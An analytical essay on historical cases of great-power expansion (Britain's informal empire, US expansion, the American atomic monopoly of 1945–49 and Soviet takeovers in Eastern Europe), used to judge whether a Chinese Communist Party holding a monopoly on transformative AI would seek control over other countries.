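*The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) argued that British policy hardly changed over the nineteenth century, and that its principle was "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". Historians had previously thought that Britain lost interest in empire in the middle of the century, when it adopted free trade, and regained it after about 1880. Gallagher and Robinson pointed out that Britain took seven territories between 1841 and 1851, including Hong Kong, New Zealand, Natal and the Gold Coast in Africa, and Sind and the Punjab in the Indian subcontinent.

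In their account, Britain wanted secure conditions for trade and investment, and safe sea routes to India. Britain usually began with a commercial treaty, which it sometimes imposed by force. As trade grew, local landowners and merchants came to depend on it and defended it in their own country's politics, so Britain had less need to interfere. Argentina and Brazil are the main examples. By 1913 British investors had £999 million in Latin America, over a quarter of all their foreign investment, although Britain governed almost none of the region.

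Britain turned to formal rule when a local government could not provide these conditions, or when a rival threatened to take the territory first. Both happened in Egypt, where foreign loans had ruined the government's finances by the 1870s. Britain and France took joint control of those finances to protect the lenders, which provoked a nationalist revolt in 1881. Britain invaded in 1882, partly to secure the Suez Canal and partly to keep France out. The prime minister, William Gladstone, meant to restore the Egyptian ruler and leave, but the invasion had damaged the state so badly that it could not function without British troops, who stayed for decades.

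Britain also preferred informal control in China. The Opium War helped destabilise the Qing dynasty, which then almost lost the country to the Taiping rebels. Britain could have used this weakness to take more, and it did fight China again in the late 1850s for further trading rights. But Gallagher and Robinson think the British government saw China's weakness as an embarrassment and tried to keep the dynasty in power.

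Even with its lead, Britain could coerce only governments that were too weak to resist, and it traded with stronger ones on their terms. The United States and Russia, for example, refused to open their markets fully, and Britain could not force them to.

D. C. M. Platt, a historian of British trade, made the best-known attack on Gallagher and Robinson's argument. In *The Imperialism of Free Trade: Some Reservations* (1968), he objected that it misrepresented what the mid-Victorians thought government was responsible for. He argued that ministers saw it as their job to open markets, but left merchants to make money in them. If he was right, much of what Gallagher and Robinson called imperial policy was simply commerce.

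A related objection is that the term "informal empire" covers too much. *Informal Empire* (Attard, 2022) traces seventy years of argument over it. Martin Lynn, who studied West Africa, asked whether informal imperialism is ever really imperialism. Andrew Thompson called Britain's informal empire in Argentina a myth in 1992, though he later thought the idea still worth debating. The objection is persuasive for Argentina, whose leaders wanted British railways and loans and defaulted on their debts when they ran out of money. It is much weaker for China, where Britain killed thousands of people to get its terms.

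The same confusion can arise over the CCP. A country that borrows from Chinese banks and buys Chinese cameras is in roughly Argentina's position, but at level four Beijing would have to be able to overrule a government that wanted to refuse. Gallagher and Robinson are right, though, that a refusal to annex land does not show a reluctance to control it. China's lack of colonies and small number of overseas bases are therefore better evidence about level five than about level four.

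Informal control can lead to occupation, as it did in Egypt. Gladstone did not set out to rule Egypt, and the party might not want to rule Brazil or the Philippines. But if its pressure made a government collapse, the party would have to choose between running the country and leaving it to chaos or to somebody else.

Britain used its lead to impose a moral cause on other countries as well as to profit. Campaigners at home persuaded the government to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, and the navy seized slave ships and pressed Brazil to stop importing slaves, even though this harmed British influence there. Kissinger observed that the Chinese Communist Party has no comparable mission abroad, but the causes a dominant state promotes can change within a generation. Britain itself had been the leading slave-trading nation until shortly before it banned the trade in 1807.

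### Why the United States waited

By 1885 the United States was the richest country in the world but still a minor military and diplomatic power, according to Princeton University Press' summary of *From Wealth to Power*. Fareed Zakaria wrote that book, published in 1998, to explain the delay. He identified 54 occasions between 1865 and 1908 when the United States had an opportunity to expand its influence abroad, and checked whether it took them. FEE's review of *From Wealth to Power* (1999) gives his totals:

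| Period | Opportunities | Taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865–1889 | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| 1889–1908 | 32 | 25 | 78% |

In the first period, the United States made its most important expansion in 1867, when it bought Alaska from Russia. The Senate blocked most other plans to expand. It did not approve a treaty to buy the Danish West Indies, and in 1870 it rejected the annexation of the Dominican Republic, whose president had offered his country to the United States. In the second period, the United States annexed Hawaii and, after defeating Spain in 1898, took Puerto Rico and the Philippines and occupied Cuba.

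Zakaria tests two explanations of why states expand: defensive realism, in which they expand when they feel threatened, and classical realism, in which they expand when they become more powerful. He prefers a version of the second, which he calls state-centred realism, in which a country's wealth matters only if its government can use it. "Statesmen, not nations, confront the international system", he writes, as quoted in the Mises Review. In the 1870s American presidents had a tiny civil service and army, and Congress fought them for control of foreign policy. By the 1890s the presidency was stronger, the civil service more professional and the navy modern, so presidents could act on ambitions that some of their predecessors had shared.

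According to Sabet's review of *From Wealth to Power*, state-centred realism explained 15 of the 22 decisions in the first period better than defensive realism did. Defensive realism explained two better, and the other five were unclear. Threats from abroad tended to make the United States more cautious, the opposite of what defensive realism predicts.

The count gives Alaska, which is larger than Mongolia, the same weight as a minor naval project, and it depends on Zakaria's judgement of what was a real opportunity. FEE's reviewer adds that President James Polk governed with an even weaker state in the 1840s and still took California and much of what is now the American south-west from Mexico. Sabet thinks that Zakaria's explanation is close to circular, because economic growth itself created the need for a larger government. That makes it hard to tell whether the United States expanded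 because its state was stronger or because it was richer. He also suspects that people were tired after the Civil War. Lynn-Jones, in *Realism and America's Rise*, accepts that American leaders sought a larger role when they saw their power increase, but finds the case against defensive realism more stimulating than convincing.

Polk's war with Mexico is a serious problem for Zakaria's theory, though less serious than it seems. Polk took thinly populated neighbouring land, which required a much less capable state than governing the Philippines did. A weak state may therefore hinder distant expansion more than expansion across a land border.

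If Zakaria is right, the American delay between growing rich and expanding gives little reason to expect a similar delay from China. The party can already tax, conscript and build on a far larger scale than any American president could in 1870, and no Senate can reject its treaties. The theory therefore implies that China should have become more expansionist as it grew rich, rather than decades later. The record partly supports this. China has enforced its claims far harder since 2008, but unlike the United States after 1889, it has not annexed any new country or island group, and it has faced stronger opponents than Spain.

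### The turn away from annexation

American annexations nearly stopped while American power was growing fastest. The United States made 24% of the world's manufactured goods in 1900 and 39% in 1928. Between those years, its only sizeable purchase of inhabited land was the Danish West Indies, in 1917.

The war in the Philippines had made annexation less attractive. More than 4,000 American soldiers died. Perhaps 200,000 or more Filipino civilians also died, most of them from hunger and disease. Some American opponents of annexation said that ruling a people without their consent betrayed the founding principles of the United States. Others did not want millions of Asians under the American flag.

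The United States preferred to control its smaller neighbours without annexing them, which is level three. In 1901 it made Cuba accept an American right to intervene as a condition of ending the US occupation. American marines later occupied Nicaragua, Haiti and the Dominican Republic, in some cases for almost twenty years, and American officials ran their customs houses to make sure foreign creditors got paid.

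In the 1930s the United States loosened its control over Latin America and the Philippines. Franklin Roosevelt promised to be a "good neighbour", the last American occupying troops left Haiti in 1934, and the United States gave up its treaty right to intervene in Cuba. Congress also promised the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition, partly because American farmers wanted protection from Philippine sugar. No rival forced any of these decisions. The United States had found it could get most of what it wanted from Latin America without troops, and the Depression had made occupation harder to justify.

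| Case | Lead | What it took | What it left alone | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in China, 1839–42 | overwhelming on the water | Hong Kong, trading rights, money | the rest of China | the difficulty of ruling it, and satisfaction with trade |
| Britain in Latin America | large at sea and in finance | trade, investment and influence | almost all territory | cooperative local governments |
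| United States, 1865–89 | a rich economy, but a weak state | Alaska and minor gains | most of the Caribbean and Pacific | Congress |
| United States, 1889–1908 | large over Spain and the islands | Hawaii, Puerto Rico, the Philippines | Cuba's formal independence, Canada, Mexico | opposition at home, and Filipino resistance |
| United States, 1909–34 | overwhelming in the Caribbean | control of several governments | their formal independence | the burden of occupation, and cheaper influence |

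These cases partly support the objection to the peaceful reading. Both countries used their new power to take things they had previously left alone. Anyone who took America's behaviour in 1885 as a sign of its national character would have been badly wrong. But growing power led to control more often than to annexation, and the United States annexed less when it was strongest. A China that followed their example would be more likely to reach levels three and four than level five.

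### What offensive realism predicts for China

John Mearsheimer, whose theory of offensive realism informed the study of Song and Ming strategy, uses the United States as his model for how China will behave. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that a state among rivals it cannot trust can best survive by dominating its own region and preventing rivals from dominating theirs. The United States did this by expanding across North America, driving the European empires out of its neighbourhood and later helping to defeat Germany and Japan.

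He expects China to imitate it by trying to become much stronger than Japan, India and Russia, to push American forces out of Asia, and to tell its neighbours what foreign policies they may have. He thinks a campaign to conquer those neighbours is possible but unlikely. His prediction is therefore level three, which is less alarming than many warnings about Chinese world conquest.

Mearsheimer thinks no state can dominate the whole world, because armies cannot easily cross an ocean and land against a strong defender. He makes one exception, for a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could attack others without fear of retaliation. A monopoly on transformative AI could fall under the same exception. Under his theory, the party would then have no reason to limit its expansion to Asia, although the United States stopped short of world conquest when it alone had the atomic bomb.

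Critics argue that nuclear weapons make expansion unnecessary. Kenneth Waltz, the leading defensive realist, thought that a state able to destroy an attacker's cities is safe however strong its rivals become. China has hundreds of warheads, so nobody is likely to invade it, and it does not need to control Korea or Vietnam to survive. Mearsheimer replies that nuclear powers still compete and sometimes fight, as China and the Soviet Union did in 1969. The party also fears foreign subversion, which warheads cannot deter. If AI could find and disable a state's warheads, that state would no longer feel safe relying on them. A state with a monopoly on such AI would have less to fear from others.

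Another argument is that nationalism has made foreign countries harder to control. In the nineteenth century Britain ruled India with an army made up mostly of Indians, and sent many of them to fight in China. By the 1940s too many Indians wanted a country of their own for this to continue. France later failed in Algeria, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, all against much weaker opponents. A Chinese army in Luzon would probably meet similar resistance.

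Nationalism is a good reason to doubt level five. It is less of an obstacle to level three or four, since Britain set China's tariffs without a garrison in Beijing. Nationalism also doesn't always defeat an occupier. The party has held Tibet since 1951 with far more soldiers and settlers than Tibetans could resist, and AI might reduce the number of people needed for such an occupation.

### Whether conquest pays

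Another argument is that land is worth less than it used to be. A medieval king who took a province gained its harvests, but if a modern conqueror takes a city of software engineers, they may leave or stop working.

Peter Liberman tested this in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) by examining what occupiers extracted from industrial societies. His cases include Germany's occupation of western Europe in the Second World War, Japan's empire in Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless occupiers could make conquest pay. In 1941 and 1942, for example, France's payments to Germany came to more than a third of French output. French officials and managers did most of the work of producing and collecting what Germany took, and only a small minority of the population actively resisted.

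Liberman argues that industry makes a society easier to exploit as well as richer. A modern economy has tax records, banks, railways and large factories, which an occupier can take over from the top. Its people depend on wages and rations, so they have a lot to lose by refusing to cooperate. Modern communications can also help the police find resisters. But the gains may not last. The Soviet Union took factories and cheap coal from Eastern Europe after 1945, but by the 1970s it was subsidising the region with cheap oil.

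In *Producing Security* (2005), Stephen Brooks reached the opposite conclusion about today's richest economies. He argues that multinational companies have spread production across so many countries that a conqueror would capture only part of the supply chain. Foreign investors would leave and foreign suppliers would stop deliveries. An occupier would also have to restrict travel and communication to prevent resistance, which would damage the exchange of ideas that advanced industries depend on. Taiwan's chip factories, which rely on foreign suppliers, are an extreme example.

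Liberman's and Brooks's findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liberman's best evidence comes from economies based on coal, steel and farming, while Brooks limits his claim to advanced economies with globalised production. Conquest could still be profitable where wealth comes from oil, minerals or farmland. Mongolia's copper would be easier to exploit by force than Japan's car industry. Liberman's argument also depends on the conqueror being willing to be brutal, and the party's treatment of Xinjiang gives little reason to doubt that it would be.

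Profit matters least in the places the party is most likely to try to take, such as Taiwan. Beijing demanded Taiwan decades before the island made advanced chips, and would probably still want it if the chip factories were destroyed. Profit is a stronger reason not to take countries the party does not claim. If Chinese companies could buy copper from an obedient Mongolian government, for example, Beijing would gain little by governing Mongolia directly.

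## The United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No state has come closer to the clear nuclear superiority that Mearsheimer thinks could let a great power dominate the world. The Soviet Union ended the war with troops in more than ten foreign countries, and those troops were controlled by a Leninist party, a disciplined organisation that tolerates no rivals. A CCP with a monopoly on transformative AI would be the first to combine a lead like America's with a government like the Soviet Union's.

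### A monopoly with very few bombs

In 1945 the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods, but its nuclear arsenal was tiny. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count, while a historical table by Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner | American armed forces at mid-year (millions) |
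|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 12.1 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.4 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1.6 |

The United States could have used fewer bombs at short notice than even the official count suggests. In early 1947, the civilian commission that had just taken over the bombs from the army found no complete weapons, only parts for perhaps seven. The Soviet Union demobilised too, from about 11 million troops to just under three million by 1948, but it had far more soldiers near Western Europe than the United States did.

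American planners doubted that the bomb could win a war. A military committee reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The war plan approved that December assumed that the Red Army would overrun Western Europe during the bombing. The Western allies would hold Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back, much as they had between 1942 and 1945. Soviet planners seem to have expected a similar war. Neither side, then, seems to have thought that its nuclear monopoly gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

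The American nuclear monopoly ended just as it was becoming more useful. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, although the CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date. The United States had 1,169 bombs by 1953, so if the CIA had been right, American leaders would have had several years with both a monopoly and enough bombs to destroy most Soviet cities.

### What Washington took and left alone

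The United States gained a great deal of influence in these years but very little land. It occupied Japan and part of Germany, and its officials drafted Japan's new constitution. It took over Japan's former island territories in the Pacific as a United Nations trusteeship. In April 1949 it signed the North Atlantic Treaty with Canada and ten West European countries. Holloway thinks the bomb made it more willing to make this commitment. The alliance is a form of level three, but most of the European governments had asked for American protection.

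American leaders had expected to do less in Europe than they did. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) attributes their failure to pull back to the threat of preventive aggression, in which a rival attacks countries before they finish arming to defend themselves. A power can therefore acquire lasting obligations abroad without planning to.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or fight for Eastern Europe. It gave the Philippines independence in 1946, as Congress had promised. It also let the CCP defeat China's Nationalist government, which Washington had armed and financed. The Communists won the decisive battles of that war while the United States still had its nuclear monopoly.

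The bomb did not bring many concessions either, because a nuclear monopoly gives little leverage over a government that doubts the bomb will be used. American diplomats hoped the bomb would make Moscow more willing to compromise at a conference in London in September 1945. Stalin instead adopted what he called a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness", because he thought that giving way would invite more pressure. Holloway finds that President Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. He came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

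### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. The offer began with a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the report proposed an international authority that would own all the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee every nuclear laboratory and plant, inspect countries for secret programmes, and license peaceful uses. The authority would also do advanced research, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a weapons project.

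Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added sanctions for countries that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would start destroying its bombs only once the system was in place.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse. It did not want Western inspectors on its territory. Without a veto, it could expect to lose most votes in the Security Council, where the United States had more friends. It would have had to stop its own bomb project at once while the Americans kept their weapons for an unspecified time. Stalin had made that project a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and Soviet spies were already supplying it with designs from Los Alamos. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that all countries first ban and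 destroy their bombs and then agree on controls. Washington refused because it could not have checked that the Soviet Union had stopped work on a bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning any of several causes would have been enough. They think the American government had itself given up hope by mid-1946. Oppenheimer later described the plan as a negotiating position.

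If Moscow had accepted the plan, the result would have been close to a singleton in nuclear matters. Dialogue Review, summarising an argument by Nick Bostrom, treats the plan as the gentler of two ways the United States might have turned its lead into permanent control, the other being a first strike. The CCP would face a similar difficulty if it offered to share control of transformative AI. Other governments would want it to give up its lead before they accepted inspections and gave guarantees, and the party would want the opposite order.

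### The arguments for preventive war

Some Americans and Britons thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to press Moscow to accept a world government, with war as the alternative. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war, though other scholars think he wanted a threat strong enough to make war unnecessary.

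According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war also influenced American military planning after 1945, but officers were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal.

The best-known official calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said the country should consider starting a war of aggression for the sake of peace. Major General Orvil Anderson of the air force said he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week, and his superiors suspended him. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) gave the argument that America's effective lead would never be larger, because a few hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to destroy its industrial centres however many more bombs America built. It also gave the objections that Anderson could bomb factories but not the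 finished weapons the Soviet Union had hidden, and that the Red Army would meanwhile take Western Europe.

TIME guessed that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 60 bombs. Holloway reports that at the end of 1949 it had only enough plutonium for its second and third bombs, so the true number was probably below that range. American leaders could not have known this, and their uncertainty made an attack look more dangerous than it may have been. The timing of the debate resembles what Fravel found in China's territorial disputes, where leaders became more willing to fight as their position weakened.

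### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs explains American restraint well until about 1948, but less well after that. The shortage was also always partly a result of American choices. A government bent on conquest would have built bombs faster and kept more troops to invade after using them. AI would have no close equivalent to this shortage, because a state that had trained one powerful model could run as many copies as its computers allowed. The number of chips, robots and weapons the state could build might still limit it for a while.

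The Red Army was a more durable obstacle. It threatened Western Europe, so even if an atomic campaign had succeeded, the United States would probably have lost the allies it most wanted to protect. China's rivals could not rely on a conventional army to deter the party in the same way if it controlled weapons that could defeat any army. Their nuclear missiles might still deter it, unless AI could disable those too.

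Americans were also tired of war. In January 1946 thousands of soldiers demonstrated in Manila and elsewhere because they were not going home fast enough, and Congress wanted them home too. An occupation of the Soviet Union would have taken millions of men. War-weariness would restrain the CCP much less, because it does not face elections and AI could do work that once required conscripts.

Moral objections are harder to measure. Truman defended the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki but did not want to use the weapon again, and the Korean War offers some evidence that he meant it. In 1950 the United States had 299 bombs, far more than the Soviet Union, and Chinese troops were driving the American army south, but Truman did not seriously consider using the bomb. He also had practical reasons, including the lack of good targets, the opposition of American allies and the danger of a wider war.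 Moral objections might matter less with AI, because an attack need not kill many people. Dialogue Review raises the question of what would have happened if a state could have disarmed every other country at the click of a switch, without loss of life.

Finally, Washington expected its nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. Leaders who thought they had until the mid-1950s could put off deciding whether to use it against the Soviet Union, and they lost much of that choice when the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Whether the CCP could also wait would depend on how long it expected its own lead to last. If it thought the Americans were a year behind, it would have much less time to decide.

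The Red Army and American leaders' horror of starting another war were probably the main restraints on the United States. Transformative AI might remove a military obstacle like the Red Army. The horror of war depended on who was in charge, and the United States might have acted differently if Groves or von Neumann had controlled its nuclear monopoly.

### What the Soviet Union did with its armies

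Stalin had no monopoly, but he controlled the land his armies held. He treated the countries within their reach very differently.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost their independence altogether. The Russian empire had ruled them until the First World War. In 1939 Stalin agreed with Hitler that they fell within the Soviet sphere, then made them accept Soviet bases. In June 1940 he sent in more troops, staged elections with a single list of candidates, and annexed all three countries that August. The Red Army drove the Germans out in 1944 and 1945, and Stalin kept the countries. In one operation in March 1949, Soviet forces deported more than 90,000 people from the three countries. Stalin also took northern Bukovina from Romania, although it had never belonged to Russia.

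Moscow kept separate states in Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and the Soviet zone of Germany, and put communists in charge of them. In Hungary, the communists took power gradually.

The Red Army had occupied all of Hungary, a former German ally, by April 1945. That November the occupiers allowed a fairly free election, in which the Smallholders, a party of farmers and the middle class, won 57% of the vote and the Communists 17%. Marshal Voroshilov, the Soviet general who headed the Allied commission in Budapest, still insisted on a coalition government. The Communists got the interior ministry, which controlled the police.

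In March 1946 the Hungarian Communists and their partners used demonstrations and threats to make the Smallholders expel about 20 of their deputies. Mátyás Rákosi, the Communist leader, later compared his method to slicing salami. At the start of 1947 the political police announced that they had found a conspiracy and began arresting Smallholders. Parliament refused to lift the immunity of the party's general secretary, Béla Kovács, so Soviet soldiers arrested him and took him to the Soviet Union. In May, while the prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, was on holiday in Switzerland, the police accused him of involvement in the alleged conspiracy. He resigned in exchange for his young son, who was still in Hungary.

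The Hungarian Communists cheated in the election of August 1947 and still won only 22% of the vote, but by then they could control the parties around them. In June 1948 they absorbed the Social Democrats. In May 1949 voters were given only one list of candidates, and in August parliament adopted a constitution on the Soviet model. The takeover had taken about four years. Hungary kept its flag and its legal independence, but Moscow controlled far more of its politics than level three usually implies.

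Czechoslovakia became communist even though the Red Army had left in late 1945. Its Communists won 38% of the vote in a free election in 1946. In February 1948 most of the non-communist ministers resigned in protest at Communist appointments in the police. The Communists then filled the streets with supporters and armed workers until the president accepted a government they controlled. Yugoslavia's Communists had won power largely by their own efforts. After Stalin broke with their leader, Tito, in 1948, Stalin tried to bring him down by economic pressure and subversion but did not invade.

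Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944 and lost about a tenth of its land. It also had to pay heavy reparations and lease Moscow a naval base near Helsinki. In a treaty of April 1948, it promised to fight Germany or any German ally that attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. But it kept free elections and private business, and its Communists lost the interior ministry that year. For decades Finnish leaders took care not to offend Moscow, which makes Finland a good example of level three.

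The Soviet Union gave up its position in northern Iran. British and Soviet troops had occupied the country in 1941 and promised to leave within six months of the war's end. The British left on time, but Soviet troops stayed past the deadline of 2 March 1946 and protected separatist governments in the Azerbaijani and Kurdish areas. Iran complained to the United Nations with American support, and its prime minister offered Moscow an oil concession, which needed parliament's approval. Soviet troops left in May. By the end of the year the Iranian army had retaken the north, and in 1947 parliament rejected the oil deal. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

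| Case | Lead | What it took | What it left alone | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–49 | sole owner of the bomb, but few bombs | alliances, bases, occupation of Japan and part of Germany | the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, China | the Red Army, and reluctance to start a war |
| Soviet Union in the Baltic states | overwhelming | all three countries | nothing | none that was effective |
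| Soviet Union in Hungary | overwhelming | control of the government | legal independence | caution about Western reactions, until 1947 |
| Soviet Union in Finland | large, but Finland had fought well | land, reparations, a base, a treaty | elections and private business | the likely difficulty of occupation |
| Soviet Union in Iran | large over Iran, but not over its supporters | nothing lasting | the whole country | American and British opposition |

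### Security, ideology or opportunity

Germany had invaded Russia twice in 30 years, and about 27 million Soviet citizens died in the second war, so Stalin wanted friendly governments in the countries an invader would cross. Security also explains why he cared more about Poland than about Iran and accepted a neutral Finland. But Hungarian farmers had to give up their land to collective farms, and security doesn't explain that, because losing their land didn't make them less likely to welcome an invader.

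Ideology better explains why Stalin imposed communist governments in Eastern Europe. Milovan Djilas, a Yugoslav communist who met Stalin several times, recalled him saying in 1945 that each side would impose its own social system as far as its army could reach. Stalin also trusted only parties he controlled, so a friendly non-communist government was not enough for him. But ideology does not explain well why he stopped where he did. He gave Greek communists little help in their civil war, and in 1945 he urged the CCP to come to terms with the Nationalists.

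Opportunity best explains where Stalin expanded. He took most where he had an army and nobody could make him leave, and gave way in Iran, where he was less willing to risk a confrontation. Djilas wrote that Stalin later agreed it had been a mistake not to occupy Finland, and said the Soviets had worried too much about the Americans. If Djilas remembered this accurately, Finland stayed free partly because Stalin overestimated American resolve.

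The evidence about Soviet motives is still incomplete. According to an older survey of Cold War scholarship published by the British Association for American Studies, more Soviet documents would probably not settle the matter, because historians still disagreed about American motives despite having a mass of American documents. Historians have since learned much more about what Stalin decided from archives opened after 1991, but they still disagree about why he made those decisions.

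### Which country is the better guide to the CCP

The CCP resembles the Soviet Communist Party more than any American government. It learned from Soviet advisers how to run a state, and it still keeps party committees inside ministries, companies and the army. It allows no independent court or opposition party to challenge a decision to use force. Two of the American restraints, public weariness and moral objection, depended partly on elections and a free press. How far party leaders restrain one another is a separate question.

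The CCP gave North Korea more independence than Stalin gave Eastern Europe. It withdrew its army and left Kim Il Sung free to purge Korean communists who had close ties to China. Outside the territory it claims, the CCP has never built anything like the Soviet bloc.

China also lacks the position that made those takeovers possible. In 1945 the Soviet army was already in Budapest and Warsaw, the old states had collapsed, and communists who had spent the war in Moscow were ready to take office. Beijing has no army in Japan, Brazil or Germany, and no party there ready to govern on its behalf. An AI monopoly would not create either, though it might let the Chinese Communist Party watch and threaten foreign politicians from a distance, as Soviet officers and Hungarian police did in person.

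Chinese leaders have studied the Soviet collapse for decades. In December 2012 Xi Jinping told officials that the Soviet party fell because its beliefs had wavered, it had lost control of the army, and nobody had been man enough to resist. These lessons mostly concern power at home. Some Chinese scholars also blame the arms race and the burden of supporting allies and fighting in Afghanistan, which suggests that an empire costs more than it returns. That lesson would lose much of its force if AI made control abroad much less expensive. The lesson of 1989 would still apply. That year Mikhail Gorbachev declined to use troops to save communist governments in Eastern Europe, and within about two years the Soviet Union itself had collapsed. Party leaders who remember this may hesitate to take control of foreign countries, but be even more reluctant to give up control once they have it.

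The Soviet record is therefore the better guide to how the party would treat a country it felt it had to control. The American record is more useful for judging whether a monopoly by itself creates a wish for conquest, and the American atomic monopoly mostly did not. We don't know how Stalin would have behaved if he had had the only atomic bombs. He stopped where he expected strong resistance, which is a reason to worry about a Leninist party that nobody could resist.

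### How writers on AGI use the nuclear analogy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Ferguson compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, though he calls the analogy imperfect. The United States again has the lead. Ferguson finds American self-restraint in the 1940s striking, but he argues that unless Xi trusts the United States to show such restraint now, China may act before the lead grows. It might, for example, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare Washington to object. If the party instead had a monopoly on transformative AI, Americans would have to decide whether to trust its restraint.

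In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks those who want to reach AGI first what they would do with a lead of a year or two. They could sabotage foreign laboratories, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy the economic growth while rivals catch up. Gwern says that attacking Moscow, as von Neumann proposed, might in theory have preserved the American nuclear monopoly but was never going to happen. He thinks Washington would have been better off without the bomb. His question also applies to Beijing, and one cannot assume that the party would be as unwilling as Truman to choose the violent options.

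The most important difference from 1945 is that several countries already have nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon points to North Korea, whose small arsenal protects it from invasion by states with much larger economies.

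If he is right, an AI monopoly would be weaker than the atomic one in an important way, because in 1945 no other country could retaliate with an atomic bomb. His argument applies less well to Vietnam or the Philippines, which have no nuclear weapons, or to a government that Beijing could subvert without invading. He concedes that he would have no good answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders. Another contributor adds that leaders might attack a rival's AI projects first even if they only believed the rival was close to disarming them.

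The technologies also spread differently. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, notes that software is easy to copy and conceal, unlike missiles, which governments can count. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development and that its science is more widely known than that of the early bomb. This suggests that a monopoly on AI would be hard to keep. But Zaidi and Dafoe also observe that improving a nuclear arsenal gains a state little once it can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops mattering. A leader could therefore keep pulling ahead even after others had copied its earlier systems.

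In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that agreements are especially hard to reach with dictatorships, and that partial enforcement may work better than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the period is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. Under Truman, the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years without trying to conquer the world. This shows that such restraint is possible, but a single case can't show how often it would happen.

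## What a monopoly on transformative AI would change

Transformative AI could do far more than a few atomic bombs did to weaken the obstacles that restrained the United States in the late 1940s. It would not, by itself, make a state want to annex territory that didn't interest it, in the way that annexing Korea didn't interest the Qing dynasty.

### When expansion pays

A short formula shows how obstacles and motives combine. A government that weighed an expansion coolly would go ahead if

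pG − C − (1 − p)L + D > 0

Here p is the chance of success, G is the value of the prize, C is the cost of winning and holding it, L is the further loss if the attempt fails, and D is the expected gain in security. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

| Situation | p | G | C | L | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivals, large appetite for land | 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 200 | 0 | −140 |
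| AI monopoly, large appetite | 0.95 | 100 | 10 | 200 | 0 | +75 |
| AI monopoly, small appetite | 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 0 | −10.5 |
| AI monopoly, small appetite, security at stake | 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 20 | +9.5 |

An ambitious government does not expand while its rivals are strong, but does once it has a monopoly on transformative AI. A government that puts little value on land does not expand even with a 95% chance of success, and certain success would leave it no better off than if it had not tried.

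The last row is the most important for the Chinese Communist Party. A security gain of 20 could stand for a 20-percentage-point cut in the risk of a disaster that the party counts as a loss of 100, such as a foreign AI able to overthrow it. A gain that size is enough to make a government act even though it has little use for the territory. So evidence that the party wants little land, such as its border treaties, doesn't show that it would leave other countries alone.

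If the gains from expansion outweigh the losses, expansion is better than doing nothing, but a policy with smaller losses might be better still. Leaders also do not always weigh gains against losses. The Yongle emperor, for example, invaded Vietnam partly out of fury.

### Defeat in war

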